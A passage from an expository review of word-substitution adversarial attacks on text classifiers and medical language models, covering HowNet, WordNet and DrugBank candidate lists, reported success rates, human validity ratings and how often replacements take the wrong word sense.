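None of the words just listed means "pie". Most fit the sentence only grammatically, and some change more than the food. Replacing "pie" with "ham", for example, turns the dish from a container into a meal. "Break" is presumably on the list because one of its senses, perhaps a break for a snack, has the same label as "pie", but nobody would understand "the break dish" that way.

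In a film review, such a swap usually doesn't affect the test much. The reviewer's opinion doesn't depend on the dish, so if swapping in "cheese" changes the classifier's label from negative to positive, the classifier has made a mistake.

Natural language inference is different because replacing one word can change the right answer. A classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise "A woman is taking a pie out of the oven" entails the hypothesis "A woman is holding a pie". If an attack changes the hypothesis to "A woman is holding a pizza", entailment is no longer correct. The classifier is then right to change its answer, but the attack would still count this as a success.

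The 2019 version of the paper included a Chinese task with the same weakness, in which a classifier decides whether two questions have the same meaning. For example, "How do I bake a pie?" and "How do I bake a pizza?" have different meanings. On this task, the HowNet attack had a success rate of 78.4% against BERT, compared with 71.1% for an attack that used a Chinese thesaurus. Zang and colleagues reported no human ratings in that version, so it isn't clear how many of the extra successes were real errors by the classifier.

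In one inference example printed in the 2020 paper, the attack seems to have corrected the classifier. In the premise, a woman holds a dog on a purple leash. The hypothesis is "A man is holding a leash on someone else dog", and BERT or the other victim model first classified the pair as "entailment". The attack replaced "dog" with "canine", a good synonym, and the output changed to "contradiction". On an ordinary reading, "contradiction" was right from the start, because the person in the premise is a woman.

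### Searching with a particle swarm

An attack has far more combinations to search when each word has a dozen candidates instead of three. Zang and colleagues searched them with particle swarm optimization, a method loosely based on how birds flock.

The attack keeps a population of altered versions of the text. It records the best version each member has reached and the best the whole population has reached, where "best" means that the victim model gives the wrong label the highest probability. In each round, a member may copy words from its own best version and from the population's best, and may also make a random new swap. The attack stops when the label changes or the rounds run out. Unlike the greedy search in PWWS, it can undo a swap that is no longer useful.

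The search takes no account of meaning. In TextAttack's version of the attack, as in its version of PWWS, no constraint does either.

### Candidates and success rates

The 2020 experiments covered IMDB film reviews, single sentences from film reviews (a dataset called SST-2) and inference (SNLI). The victim models were BERT and a two-directional LSTM. Zang and colleagues tested each source of candidates with each search method, so it is possible to see the effect of the word list on its own. These are the results against BERT:

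| Dataset | Candidates per word, WordNet and HowNet | Success with greedy search, WordNet and HowNet | Success with swarm search, WordNet and HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.55, 13.92 | 73.0%, 80.5% | 96.2%, 98.7% |
| SST-2 | 3.08, 10.97 | 64.6%, 74.8% | 80.9%, 91.2% |
| SNLI | 3.14, 12.87 | 52.7%, 66.3% | 62.6%, 78.9% |

HowNet gave the attack about four times as many candidates and a higher success rate in every comparison. Against the LSTM, HowNet with the swarm search succeeded on every IMDB review, 93.8% of SST-2 sentences and 73.4% of SNLI pairs.

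Against BERT, switching to HowNet produced the largest gain on SNLI, at 13.6 percentage points with the greedy search and 16.3 with the swarm search. SNLI is also the task where replacing a word, such as "pie" with "pizza", can change the right answer, so some of the gain may come from invalid examples. The LSTM results don't show the same pattern, however.

Zang and colleagues also tested candidates from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together, and filtered these candidates with a language model. The paper's table has the same six success rates for embeddings with the swarm search as for HowNet with a genetic search, which makes new versions from successful ones. This is probably a copying error, so neither row is useful evidence.

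The full HowNet attack also did well on automatic measures of quality. On IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT, it changed 3.69% of the words and raised the number of grammatical errors by 1.57%. The WordNet attack with a greedy search changed 4.49% and raised errors by 4.48%. Its altered reviews were also less predictable to GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers used to measure fluency. But measures of grammar and fluency can't detect that replacing "pie" with "cheese" changes the meaning of a sentence, because "She breaks the cheese dish" is still grammatical.

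Texts altered to fool one victim model often fooled the other too. For example, on SNLI pairs altered to fool the LSTM, BERT's accuracy was 59.54% for the HowNet attack and 65.34% for the WordNet attack. Such results usually count in favour of an attack, because they suggest a weakness that several classifiers share. On inference, though, two classifiers may also agree on a new answer because the substitution has changed which answer is correct.

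### What human readers made of the texts

Zang and colleagues had people evaluate 200 altered SST-2 sentences from each attack. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each sentence as positive or negative, and an altered sentence counted as valid if its majority label matched that of the original. The workers also rated whether a machine or a person had written each sentence, on a scale from 1 (machine) to 3 (human).

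| Texts | Valid, LSTM as victim | Valid, BERT as victim | Naturalness, LSTM and BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, genetic search | 65.5% | 74.5% | 2.205, 2.165 |
| WordNet, greedy search | 72.0% | 66.5% | 2.190, 2.165 |
| HowNet, swarm search | 70.5% | 72.0% | 2.210, 2.180 |

The workers' labels for unaltered sentences were right 90.0% of the time, and these sentences had a naturalness score of 2.30. All the attacks scored significantly worse on validity, but these three did not differ significantly from one another. With 200 sentences per attack, a difference would need to reach about seven or eight points to be significant, so the researchers' test could have missed a modest advantage for one attack.

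HowNet offered several times as many candidates as WordNet without a clear loss of validity. By contrast, when the researchers loosened the limits on the embedding candidates, that attack's success rate on SST-2 rose from 67.7% to 90.3% against the LSTM and from 66.2% to 83.5% against BERT, but its validity fell to 59.5% and 56.5%, significantly below the HowNet attack's.

Multiplying an attack's success rate by its validity rate gives a rough estimate of how often it finds a version that fools the classifier and keeps the original label. Against BERT on SST-2, this is about 66% of sentences for the HowNet attack (91.2% × 72.0%) and 43% for the WordNet attack (64.6% × 66.5%). Part of the difference comes from the swarm search, but the researchers didn't measure how it affects validity with WordNet candidates.

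However, the evaluation covered only sentiment, where replacing one food with another rarely matters. Leaving out inference is a large gap, because the same replacement can reverse the answer there. As in the PWWS study, the workers didn't compare altered texts with their originals, so an example could count as valid just by keeping its sentiment.

Some of the printed examples show wrong senses that this kind of evaluation would miss. One negative IMDB review mentions a film's "only bright spots", meaning its only good points. The HowNet attack changed these to "shimmering spots", which uses the sense of "bright" related to light. It also changed "worst" to "seediest", and the classifier labeled the altered review positive. In an SST-2 sentence about actors so charismatic that "you'd be happy to listen to them", "happy" became "jovial". "Happy" here means willing, a sense "jovial" doesn't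 have. Both texts still express the original opinion, so the classifier was wrong each time.

### Training on valid examples

Adversarial training adds altered texts to a classifier's training data and keeps the labels of the originals. If a label no longer fits the altered text, the classifier learns from a wrong example. Zang and colleagues tested whether such examples matter.

They used each attack to produce 692 altered sentences from the SST-2 training set, a tenth of its size, and retrained the LSTM with them. They also picked out 692 valid sentences by hand from the HowNet attack's output and trained another LSTM on those. The table gives the change in each attack's success rate, in percentage points:

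| Attack on the retrained model | Before | After WordNet examples | After HowNet examples | After hand-checked HowNet examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, genetic search | 67.70% | −0.60 | −3.53 | −5.10 |
| WordNet, greedy search | 73.30% | −3.50 | −3.13 | −3.53 |
| HowNet, swarm search | 93.80% | +0.03 | −2.93 | −4.33 |

The hand-checked examples worked best against all three attacks, although the WordNet examples came within 0.03 points of them against the WordNet attack. Both HowNet sets were the same size, so the improvement did not come from more data. It fits the idea that wrong labels make training less effective, but sentences that pass a hand check may also be clearer in other ways.

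The benefit was small. After the LSTM was trained on the hand-checked sentences, the HowNet attack still succeeded against it on 89.47% of texts.

### Adding WordNet synonyms and two-word phrases

Replacing words one at a time can break up phrases. "High school" may become "tall school", because "tall" is a synonym of "high" when the subject is a building. The BU-MHS attack, introduced in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), tries to prevent this by looking for synonyms of two-word phrases first.

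The attack joins each word to the next one and looks up the pair in WordNet. If the pair has synonyms, such as "secondary school" for "high school", the attack uses only those and does not replace the two words separately. Otherwise it collects the word's WordNet synonyms and HowNet candidates with the same part of speech. Its rule for names is much like the one in PWWS.

As the paper describes it, the HowNet rule is much looser than that of Zang and colleagues. A candidate needs to share only one sememe with the original word, rather than the full set. In the annotations that Qi and colleagues use to explain sememes, "man" and "boy" both contain "human" and "male", so "man" could become "boy". The stricter rule would reject this swap because "man" also contains "adult", while "boy" contains "child".

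The search picks the most damaging candidate for each word, as PWWS does, but doesn't fix the order of the swaps in advance. It keeps the best combination so far, tries adding each remaining swap to it, and continues until the label changes or it has made 20 swaps.

Yang and colleagues added the parts of the attack one by one, which makes their results easy to interpret. Against CNNs that read whole words, the success rates and average numbers of replacements were:

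| Dataset | WordNet words only | WordNet and HowNet words | With two-word phrases as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.58%, 4.50 | 100%, 2.07 | 100%, 2.11 |
| AG's News | 85.76%, 4.82 | 92.77%, 4.16 | 91.77%, 4.32 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 70.27%, 2.78 | 90.14%, 1.85 | 88.58%, 1.89 |

HowNet made the attack much more effective, especially on Yahoo! Answers, where the success rate rose by almost 20 points and the attack needed fewer swaps. A larger candidate set is more likely to contain one word that fools the classifier on its own, but that word may be a poor substitute. In a question about becoming a "baseball player", the version without phrases changed "baseball" to "cubicle". In a news story about a judo contest, it changed a woman's "first match" to her "first supply".

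Including phrases lowered the success rate slightly, and the argument for them is that they improve the wording. The full attack changed "baseball player" to "ballplayer" and "Olympic Games" to "Olympiad", which are clearly improvements. But Yang and colleagues support this argument only with selected examples, not human ratings.

Phrases can also have several senses, or be closely related to other phrases without being synonyms. The paper's list of good swaps includes replacing "New York" with "Empire State", which works for the state but not for the city. It also includes replacing "machine learning" with "data mining", a related field with different aims.

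### HowNet attacks on Chinese text

HowNet seems likely to suit Chinese better than English, because its makers derived the sememes from Chinese characters. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) compares a HowNet attack with three other ways of altering Chinese text.

Chinese has no spaces between words, so the attack first uses a program to split the text into words. It then replaces the most influential words one by one. The candidates are the five words that OpenHowNet scores as most similar, rather than words with identical sememes. The paper doesn't explain how the attack handles a word with several senses. In OpenHowNet's documentation, the five nearest words for the first listed sense of "apple" are all computer makers, which would be wrong substitutes in a review of fruit.

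The other three methods took replacements from a language model's predictions, from characters that sound the same and from characters that look alike. The victim models were a BERT classifier for online shopping reviews and a classifier for news topics based on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The researchers attacked 500 texts with each method.

On the shopping reviews, HowNet had the highest success rate of the four, 81.20%. It fell to 56.49% when the attack also had to keep the computed similarity between the original and altered texts above 0.9. On the news texts, the rate was 74.94% without this requirement and 75.00% with it.

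Four volunteers then rated 30 altered texts from each method, all of which had met the similarity requirement. They scored from 1 to 5 how well the original label still fitted and how fluent the text was. The shopping reviews got these average scores:

| Source of replacements | Success rate | Label still fits | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHowNet | 56.49% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Language model | 48.03% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
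| Characters that sound the same | 49.57% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Characters that look alike | 31.02% | 3.75 | 3.31 |

HowNet came last on both questions. It was also last among these four methods on the news texts, with 3.10 for the label and 3.07 for fluency. Thirty texts per method is a small sample, and characters that sound or look alike have an advantage because readers can treat them as typing errors and recover the intended word. But the language model also replaced whole words and still scored better than HowNet.

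Liu and colleagues found that the main fault in the HowNet texts was words that didn't fit the context. They suggest that most classifiers already handle common synonyms, so the attack succeeds mainly when it uses a remote or unusual one. If so, the successful texts will contain worse replacements than the candidate list as a whole, and a representative sample of the list would overstate the quality of the attack's replacements.

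In one news item, the attack changed the "director" of a Japanese animated series to the "first chair" of a band, and the topic changed from entertainment to culture. Both people lead other performers, which may be why the two words have similar meaning labels. Another swap changed a statement that a railway company "holds debts" to say that it "supposedly owes" money, which casts doubt on a reported fact.

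The printed shopping reviews are better evidence against the classifier. In one, a customer called a screen's colours "terrible" and advised against buying it. The attack changed "terrible" to "mediocre", and BERT's prediction changed from negative with 95% confidence to positive with 85% confidence. "Mediocre" is milder, but the customer still advised against buying the screen.

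## DrugBank and other specialist lists of names

Unlike WordNet and HowNet, lists of medicines and diseases connect names that refer to the same thing, even if the names differ in meaning. A dictionary would define "Advil" as a brand and "ibuprofen" as a compound, but the drug in an Advil tablet is ibuprofen. Swapping two names for the same thing should not change whether a plain statement about it is true. An expert can also check whether two names refer to the same drug, whereas it is partly a matter of taste whether "laughable" means "funny".

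### What the lists contain

A medicine has a chemical name, a generic name and a brand name, as Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names* (2024) explains. The chemical name of ibuprofen is 2-(4-isobutylphenyl) propionic acid. "Ibuprofen" is the generic name, meant for use worldwide, and its stem "-profen" marks it as an anti-inflammatory painkiller, like ketoprofen. "Advil" is a brand name for the same drug.

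DrugBank has one record for each drug, with a main name and a list of synonyms. It keeps brand names in separate fields, together with the products that carry them. A program that reads only the synonym field gets other names for the substance, while one that reads the brand fields gets names for products made from it.

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, merges many medical vocabularies and groups their terms into concepts, covering diseases, body parts, genes and much else. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) use these groups to distinguish two kinds of substitution. Replacing "colorectal cancer" with "large intestine cancer" keeps the concept, while replacing it with "malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV" keeps only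 the general type, a disease.

A UMLS concept is much like a WordNet synset, and a term can belong to several concepts. "Cold" may refer to the common cold, to low temperature or, as an abbreviation, to chronic obstructive lung disease. Looking up the term alone therefore returns a mix of candidates with different meanings, as it does in WordNet. Specialist lists have an advantage only because most of their names are less ambiguous than "cold".

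### An attack on classifiers with DrugBank names

Most experiments with these lists do not test text classifiers, and few search for the most damaging swaps. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) tests a text classifier and searches for such swaps, using DrugBank for drug names and MeSH, the thesaurus for indexing medical papers, for disease names.

The attack first finds the names of drugs and diseases in a text. An entity linker then matches each name to a record in DrugBank or MeSH. Starting with the words whose deletion most lowers the probability of the correct label, the attack tries these changes in turn:

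1. It replaces a drug or disease name with each synonym from the matching record. For other words it tries BERT's ten best guesses, if they have the right part of speech and keep the text similar enough by a computed score.
2. If that fails, it scrambles two characters of the word or adds symbols to it.
3. If that fails too, it writes numbers out as words.

Unlike the usual WordNet attack, this attack uses an entity linker to identify what a name refers to before looking for alternatives. It also replaces a name such as "pulmonary eosinophilia" as a unit.

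Mondal tested six classifiers that detect whether a sentence reports a harmful effect of a drug, using one dataset of tweets and another of sentences from medical case reports. One of the classifiers, HAN, is an older neural network, and the other five are BERT or related models.

| Victim model | Accuracy on tweets, before and after | Accuracy on case reports, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HAN | 80%, 36% | 83%, 31% |
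| BERT | 83%, 44% | 85%, 54% |
| RoBERTa | 82%, 57% | 86%, 70% |
| SciBERT | 85%, 38% | 88%, 50% |
| BioBERT | 86%, 37% | 87%, 45% |
| ClinicalBERT | 81%, 46% | 81%, 50% |

In eleven of the twelve cases, accuracy fell further than under the general attacks TextFooler, which finds replacements with word embeddings, and BAE, which uses BERT's predictions. The exception was HAN on tweets, where both general attacks lowered accuracy slightly more.

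These figures cover all the changes together, so they don't show how much DrugBank contributed. When Mondal tested each type of change separately, synonym replacement (including words predicted by BERT) lowered accuracy by 35 points on average, and character scrambling lowered it by 38. A classifier that fails as readily on "clpazoine" as on a synonym of "clozapine" may just handle unfamiliar strings badly.

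In one example, the attack changed "clozapine for schizophrenia" to "Clozapinum for dementia Praecox". Clozapinum is the Latin form of the generic name, and dementia praecox is an obsolete diagnosis. Few doctors would write the new version, but it still describes a patient who developed rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, during treatment, so the classifier was wrong when it no longer detected a harmful effect.

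Another example begins "Successful challenge with clozapine" and mentions a history of pulmonary eosinophilia, a build-up of certain white blood cells in the lungs. The attack replaced the disease's name with "Loeffler Syndrome", which is one form of it. MeSH can reasonably list a narrower term under a broader heading, because a librarian wants to find both, but the two aren't interchangeable in a patient's history. The original label is also debatable, since the sentence reports that the drug was given successfully.

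Two biomedical experts judged 100 altered texts per dataset from each attack on BERT. Their labels matched the correct ones for 94% of the tweets and 90% of the case-report sentences altered by Mondal's attack, compared with 85% and 78% for TextFooler. This is good evidence that most of the altered texts kept their labels, but the sample included misspellings and rewritten numbers as well as synonyms.

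### Tests with UMLS terms

Ming and colleagues also tested a classifier, but didn't search for swaps that would fool it. Their classifier assigns medical papers to types such as case reports or randomised controlled trials. The correct label depends on how researchers carried out a study, not on which disease they studied, so the test doesn't need true synonyms. It can replace "colorectal cancer" with "bladder cancer" without changing the correct label.

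The harshest version replaces every drug, disease and body part that the program recognises, then deletes, inserts or swaps other words at random. Ming and colleagues say the correct label stays the same, but random deletion could remove the word "randomized", which might justify a changed answer.

Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, tested entity recognition, in which a model marks the words that name a drug or disease. They used UMLS to replace those names, without checking which swaps would do the most harm. They measured the effect with F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. The F1 scores of two medical versions of BERT fell from 0.894 to 0.741 and from 0.901 to 0.739 for chemicals, and from 0.828 to 0.345 and from 0.838 to 0.362 for diseases.

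They also tested how well the models score the similarity of two sentences, changing only one sentence in each pair. The Pearson correlation with human scores rose slightly for both models, from 0.832 to 0.844 and from 0.829 to 0.869. The rank correlation rose for one model but fell from 0.813 to 0.666 for the other. The dataset has only 100 pairs, so these changes may well be noise.

A larger study of entity recognition followed in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, by Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021). BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical papers, was the most robust of the BERT models they tested. It had these F1 scores:

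| Dataset | Words changed to synonyms | Original text | With synonyms | With typing errors | With synonyms, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 6.5% | 0.937 | 0.770 | 0.745 | 0.910 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 9.9% | 0.863 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.819 |
| BC4CHEMD, chemicals | 5.3% | 0.919 | 0.678 | 0.585 | 0.923 |
| NCBI, diseases | 8.6% | 0.887 | 0.683 | 0.483 | 0.875 |

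The typing errors affected more than a third of all words, so the synonyms did a lot of damage for the number of changes. But the figures don't show that BioBERT failed to recognise genuine synonyms, because the program looked for the "most similar or related term", which need not mean the same thing. For example, it replaced "arrhythmia" with "heart conduction disorder", although not every irregular heartbeat comes from a conduction problem.

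The length of a name also matters, because the model must mark exactly where the name begins and ends, and a three-word name gives it more chances to make a mistake than a single word. Araujo and colleagues suggest that performance dropped more on disease names because their replacements were longer and looked less like the originals. Replacements for chemical names often kept the original word, as when "morphine" became "morphine sulfate".

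### Brand names in exam questions

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested question answering in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. Their benchmark, RABBITS, replaces generic drug names with brand names in multiple-choice medical exam questions. The names come from RxNorm, a US vocabulary of medicines, not from DrugBank.

The raw RxNorm data contained 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brands. The researchers removed names that could also appear as ordinary text, which left 581 generic names and 4,297 brands. Two doctors found many errors in trial swaps. The researchers then asked GPT-4o whether each brand mainly contained the paired drug and whether people, rather than animals, mainly used it. This step removed 1,247 of the remaining brands (29%). A doctor then chose one brand for each generic name, giving 525 pairs, and two doctors removed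 any questions that still didn't make sense.

The final benchmark has 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Accuracy, averaged over the two sets, changed as follows for some of the 23 models:

| Model | Generic names | Brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.36% | 87.42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.10% | 81.61% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.64% | 69.71% |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.44% | 56.89% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.36% | 73.44% |

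All these models are now long out of date. The average fall was about four percentage points. GPT-4o had a net loss of 21 questions out of 726, which is fairly small but in line with the losses of most other models.

The larger models could match brand names to generic names with over 97% accuracy when asked directly, so not knowing the names explains little of their loss in accuracy. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions from their training data. They found overlapping text for 99% of MedQA test questions in one large public training dataset, but for only 34% of MedMCQA questions. Yet accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, the opposite of what we would expect if the changed wording simply disrupted memorised answers. MedMCQA questions are much shorter, so a drug name may matter more in them.

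Another reason may be that models rely on clues in a drug's name. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (Ai2, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 showed little drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of the drugs tested. For another 12–18%, its answers seemed to depend on parts of the name such as "-pril" or "-olol". Changing "ibuprofen" to "Advil" removes this kind of clue, because both names refer to the same drug but only the generic name shows what type of drug it is.

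Changes in medical vocabulary don't always affect models much. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) compares professional and everyday medical terms on three datasets. Switching between them lowered the scores of small open models by 1.8 percentage points on average and did not lower GPT-4.1-Nano's. Adding false information to the prompts lowered scores by 6.8 and 8.0 points, respectively.

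Some drug-name attacks don't claim to use synonyms. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, replace a wrong answer in an exam question with a different drug or disease. The replacement is meant to name something different, but it must still be a wrong answer. Their opening example, which swaps laboratory measurements, nearly breaks this condition. The question asks what is most likely to be raised in a woman with a sudden severe headache, and the correct answer is blood pressure. The attack adds parathyroid hormone as an option, but the woman also has a marked vitamin D deficiency, which often raises that hormone.

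### DrugBank synonyms and drug interactions

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ColdDDI*, used DrugBank synonyms to test whether a language model relied on the exact names it had seen when predicting whether two drugs interact. If the model recognises the drugs, other names for them should make little difference to its predictions.

The researchers took names from DrugBank's synonym field and kept only those that met seven rules:

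1. The name is readable in English.
2. It has between 4 and 60 characters.
3. It contains only unaccented letters, digits, spaces and hyphens.
4. It differs from the main name in more than capitalization.
5. It isn't too similar in spelling to the main name.
6. It doesn't begin with a digit or a single letter, which excludes registry numbers and some abbreviations.
7. It has no trademark symbols.

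For rule 5, they divide the number of adjacent letter pairs two names share by the number of distinct pairs across both. The result must be below 0.6. "Clozapine" and "clozapinum" share seven of ten pairs, or 0.7, so this filter would reject Mondal's replacement. "Morphine" and "morphine sulfate" share seven of fifteen, counting pairs that include the space, or about 0.47, so that swap would pass.

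All seven rules check only the form of a name and rely on DrugBank to establish that it refers to the same drug. Only 556 of the roughly 3,800 drug pairs in a test set had a usable synonym for both drugs.

The researchers had trained the model, Llama-3.2-1B, to predict drug interactions. They tested one version that received only the drug names and another that also received facts about each drug, such as the enzymes that process it. For each pair of drugs, they made up to three variants, taking synonyms in alphabetical order. AUC is the chance that a pair with a recorded interaction gets a higher score than a pair without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

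| Information given to the model | Same answer after the swap | AUC with main names | AUC with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 73.0% | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Names and drug facts | 84.6% | 0.771 | 0.753 |

The model given only names changed its answer for 27% of pairs. It was not very accurate to begin with, so many of its answers may have been close calls that any small change could reverse. Liang and colleagues conclude that the added facts make a prediction depend on the drug rather than its name. But high agreement doesn't prove that the model with added facts recognised the synonyms, because the facts stayed the same after the swap and a model that ignored the names would also have given steady answers.

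### Errors of sense, reference and register

Specialist lists avoid many wrong-sense swaps because a name such as "sertraline" has no everyday meaning. They don't prevent every such swap, and they introduce other errors. A replacement may refer to something else, or it may refer to the right thing in a style that doesn't suit the text.

| Swap or name | Problem | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "today" read as a brand name | it is usually an ordinary word | sense |
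| "insulin" to a brand of insulin | the text may mean the hormone in the body | sense |
| "morphine" to "morphine sulfate" | the new name specifies one salt | reference |
| "alpha-tocopherol" to "vitamin E" | the new name covers a group of compounds | reference |
| a combination product to one ingredient | part of the treatment disappears | reference |
| "schizophrenia" to "dementia praecox" | the new name is obsolete | mainly register |
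| "sertraline" to "Zoloft" | the new name suits some writers better than others | register |

Gallifant and colleagues had to remove "today" and "perform" from their list because both are brand names as well as ordinary words. Today is a contraceptive sponge whose active ingredient is nonoxynol-9, so a bare lookup could change "she came in today" to "she came in nonoxynol-9". Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem when they searched Reddit for drug names for *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking*. They discarded posts that matched only an ambiguous word such as "lithium", which can also mean the battery material.

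Names of substances that occur in the body are harder to handle. A doctor who writes "her lithium was high" means a blood level, but "her insulin was high" may refer to the hormone the patient's own body produced. Replacing "insulin" with the brand name "Humulin" would then make the sentence about a medicine. The doctors who checked RABBITS found the same problem with thyroxine, calcium and vitamin A. A program can't detect this problem just by recognising "insulin" as a drug name, because it also has to determine which sense the writer intended.

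Reference errors can occur even when the program has identified the original name correctly. Ten milligrams of morphine sulfate, in its usual hydrated form, contain about 7.5 milligrams of morphine. Swapping the two names rarely matters in a sentence about pain relief, but it matters in one about dosage. In the 2020 study, Araujo and colleagues changed "warfarin" to "potassium warfarin", which specified a salt that the original sentence didn't mention.

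Brand names cause further reference errors because they often identify a particular product. The trial version of RABBITS replaced the names of some intravenous drugs with brand names for creams, and the names of some combination products with names of single drugs. It also changed "trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" to "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole". Proloprim is a brand of trimethoprim, so the ingredients are right, but doctors don't use that mixture of names.

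A brand name can refer to different drugs in different countries. Flomax is the prostate drug tamsulosin in the United States, but companies have used the name in Italy for morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory. A list that doesn't record the country doesn't show which drug the name refers to.

Two names for the same drug aren't interchangeable in every sentence either. For example, replacing the brand name with the generic one turns the informative sentence "Many patients don't realise that Advil is ibuprofen" into "Many patients don't realise that ibuprofen is ibuprofen".

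Register errors don't change the facts in a text, but register can itself carry information. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, reports how often the models used brand and generic names. Among answers that named sertraline, 35.3% of those to patients included "Zoloft", compared with 16.5% of those to clinicians. For aripiprazole (Abilify), the figures were 36.7% and 13.4%. If patients and doctors show a similar difference in their own writing, a classifier that separates patients' messages from doctors' notes could reasonably use brand names as evidence. Replacing "sertraline" with "Zoloft" might then change its answer without exposing a mistake.

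## How often the replacement has the wrong sense

An ordinary word in a news story may have five or more meanings, while most drug names have only one. A WordNet lookup with no sense filter returns synonyms for every meaning. By Chiang and Lee's count, only about a fifth of an attack's replacements fit the sense that the original word has in its sentence. But their count depends on a program that predicts each word's sense, and its predictions are often wrong.

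### Sorting the swaps

Chiang and Lee count morphological substitutions separately from matched-sense and mismatched-sense ones because these substitutions are hard to classify as either. A morphological substitution replaces a word with another form of it, such as "recommends" with "recommend", or with a word built from it, such as "recommendation".

Their material came from a public benchmark that Yoo and others made with TextAttack. They took 4,140 news items from AG's News that PWWS had altered so that a BERT classifier got the topic wrong, and sorted each replaced word *w* as follows:

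1. NLTK's disambiguator assigns one WordNet sense to *w*, based on the original text.
2. NLTK and LemmInflect, a program that generates word forms, produce a set *V* of morphological variants of *w*.
3. The matched set is the synset for the assigned sense, without *w* and the words in *V*.
4. The mismatched set contains the members of all the word's other synsets, without *w*, the words in *V* and the matched set.
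5. The program looks for the replacement in *V*, then in the matched set, then in the mismatched set, and finally among the word's antonyms. If it isn't in any of them, it counts as "other".

The order of the checks slightly affects the results. A replacement that is a synonym in both the assigned sense and another sense is counted as matched, which favours the attack. A true synonym that is also a variant of the original word is counted as morphological, which does not favour the attack.

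### The count for PWWS

PWWS replaced 26,600 words in the 4,140 texts, or between six and seven per text on average. Chiang and Lee classed 5,398 of the swaps (20.2%) as matched, meaning the replacement had the right sense, and 20,055 (75.4%) as mismatched, meaning it had the wrong one. They classed about 3.8% as morphological.

They also print the first and last successful attacks in the benchmark, chosen by position to avoid the charge of picking bad examples. The first headline was "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides". PWWS changed it to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". It replaced the verb "wins" with "profits", a synonym for the noun "win"; the noun "grant" with "yield", a synonym for the verb "grant" (to concede a point); and the verb "study" with "bailiwick", a synonym for the noun "study" (a field of knowledge). All three replacements come from the wrong part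 of speech. Later in the item, "A company" became "amp company", because "A" is also the symbol for the ampere. TextAttack's ban on changing common words presumably did not match the capitalized "A".

TextAttack looks up synonyms without checking part of speech, and a program that did check would have avoided the changes to the headline. The count therefore applies to TextAttack's version of PWWS, and a stricter version might have a lower share of mismatched swaps.

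The last example shows the limits of such a check, because both substitutions replace one noun with another. It is a report that someone had poisoned a Ukrainian presidential candidate and that a scientist had analysed his blood. PWWS changed "blood" to "lineage", which turns a medical test into genealogy, and "around the world" to "around the cosmos".

### Other classifiers and other attacks

The paper's appendix gives the same count for PWWS attacks on four classifiers trained on AG's News. The last column excludes morphological and other swaps and gives the share of the remaining synonyms that matched.

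| Victim model | Matched | Mismatched | Morphological | Other | Matched share of synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 16.8% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| LSTM | 15.7% | 74.5% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| BERT | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| RoBERTa | 16.3% | 70.2% | 4.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |

The BERT row in the appendix disagrees with the main text, although both cover 26,600 swaps. The appendix has 1,079 fewer matched swaps and 588 fewer mismatched ones, and it puts 1,788 swaps under "other". The paper doesn't explain the difference. The "other" swaps are also odd, since WordNet supplied every candidate. Perhaps the sorting program and the attack looked up some word forms differently. The main text gives a matched share of 21.2% among synonyms, which differs from the appendix figure by only three percentage points.

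All these PWWS figures come from news stories. The appendix also covers SST-2 and IMDB film reviews, but only for TextFooler, which takes its candidates from word embeddings. There is no matching count of how often PWWS uses the wrong sense in a review.

Few of the replacements in the other attacks are WordNet synonyms at all. These are the shares for attacks on BERT classifiers:

| Attack | Texts | Matched | Mismatched | Morphological | Other |
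|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | AG's News | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| TextFooler | SST-2 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 90.1% |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 1.4% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 88.3% |
| BAE | AG's News | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 89.4% |

Chiang and Lee also examined candidate sets before any search had chosen from them. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG's News and produced 30 candidates for each in three ways. One used the nearest words in an embedding space that its makers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The other two used BERT, either with the original word hidden or with the word left in place. On average, the 30 candidates contained:

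| Source of candidates | Matched synonyms | Mismatched synonyms | Antonyms | Morphological variants | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
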